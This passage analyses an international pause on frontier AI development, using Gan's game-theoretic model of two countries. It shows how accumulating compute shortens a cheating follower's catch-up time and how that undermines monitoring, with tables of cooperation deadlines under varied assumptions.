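Compute that builds up during a pause can also end the pause early. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips. If the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress has come from copying the leader's methods and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

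With a constant research speed, the catch-up time is

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

where *G* is the capability gap, δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, and *a* is the follower's own research speed. During the pause *G* stays the same, but *a* rises because the follower has more chips to use if it cheats. In Gan's full model, catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader appears as far ahead as before but has half as long to respond.

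A fixed rule for inspectors therefore stops working. Finding a breach within ten months would have been soon enough at the start of the pause, but if the breach began in month 12, the follower would already be ahead by the time inspectors found it.

How long the agreement lasts depends on what monitoring costs and how tempting a breach is. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that breaks the agreement without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If inspectors discover breaches at a rate of *m* per month, they miss one for *w* months with probability *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Cheating does not pay as long as

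3.2*e*<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0(1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>) ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to *mw* ≥ 0.383. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 from the agreement before that cost, so neither accepts an *m* above 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w*, the time available to answer a breach, is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

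| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's time to cheat also shrinks as its compute grows | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
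| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | never |

Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The figure for cheaper monitoring is 31.8 months only because the example assumes a three-year pause, which after that point ends before a cheater could catch up.

The payoffs are invented, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. At the start, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating a bad bet catches a breach in time in only 32 percent of cases, which would do little to reassure a defence ministry. The model also treats the follower passing the frozen leader as decisive, but in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts at the end of the three-year pause and still reaches the final milestone first. A government that cared only about who finishes first would find such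 a breach much less tempting.

With the high catastrophe risks from Gan's own scenario, however, cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A race right after the agreement begins would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat credible.

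### A five-year pause

Plan A stops frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restarts it in 2040. In Gan's example, cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through such a pause. Agreeing to a longer pause doesn't help. When Gan tests a 72-month pause with slower AI progress, the last workable date is month 19.1.

Running Gan's equations forward shows how little time a country would have to respond in the later years:

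| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| Start | 12 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 months |
| 2 years | 5.7 months |
| 3 years | 3.5 months |
| 4 years | 2.0 months |
| 5 years | 1.1 months |

If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, a five-year agreement would last until about month 37. To last all five years, it would need monitoring at about a sixth of the assumed cost, and the two governments would have to detect and respond to a breach within about five weeks.

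Those figures assume that compute keeps doubling every six months. Forethought reports that Plan A projects slightly less than a doubling each year, on average, between 2033 and 2040. At that rate, cooperation in Gan's example would last until about month 44. Plan A also has advantages that the example leaves out, including inspectors in the data centres and software that lets either country stop the other's chips.

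Stopping chip production during the pause would have a larger effect. With no new chips, a follower that broke the agreement would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it cheated in the first year or the fifth. This is longer than the 12 months above because its compute would not grow while it was cheating either. Better algorithms could still shorten that time. A country could look for them in experiments much smaller than a frontier training run, and inspectors would find these experiments harder to detect than a shipment of new chips.
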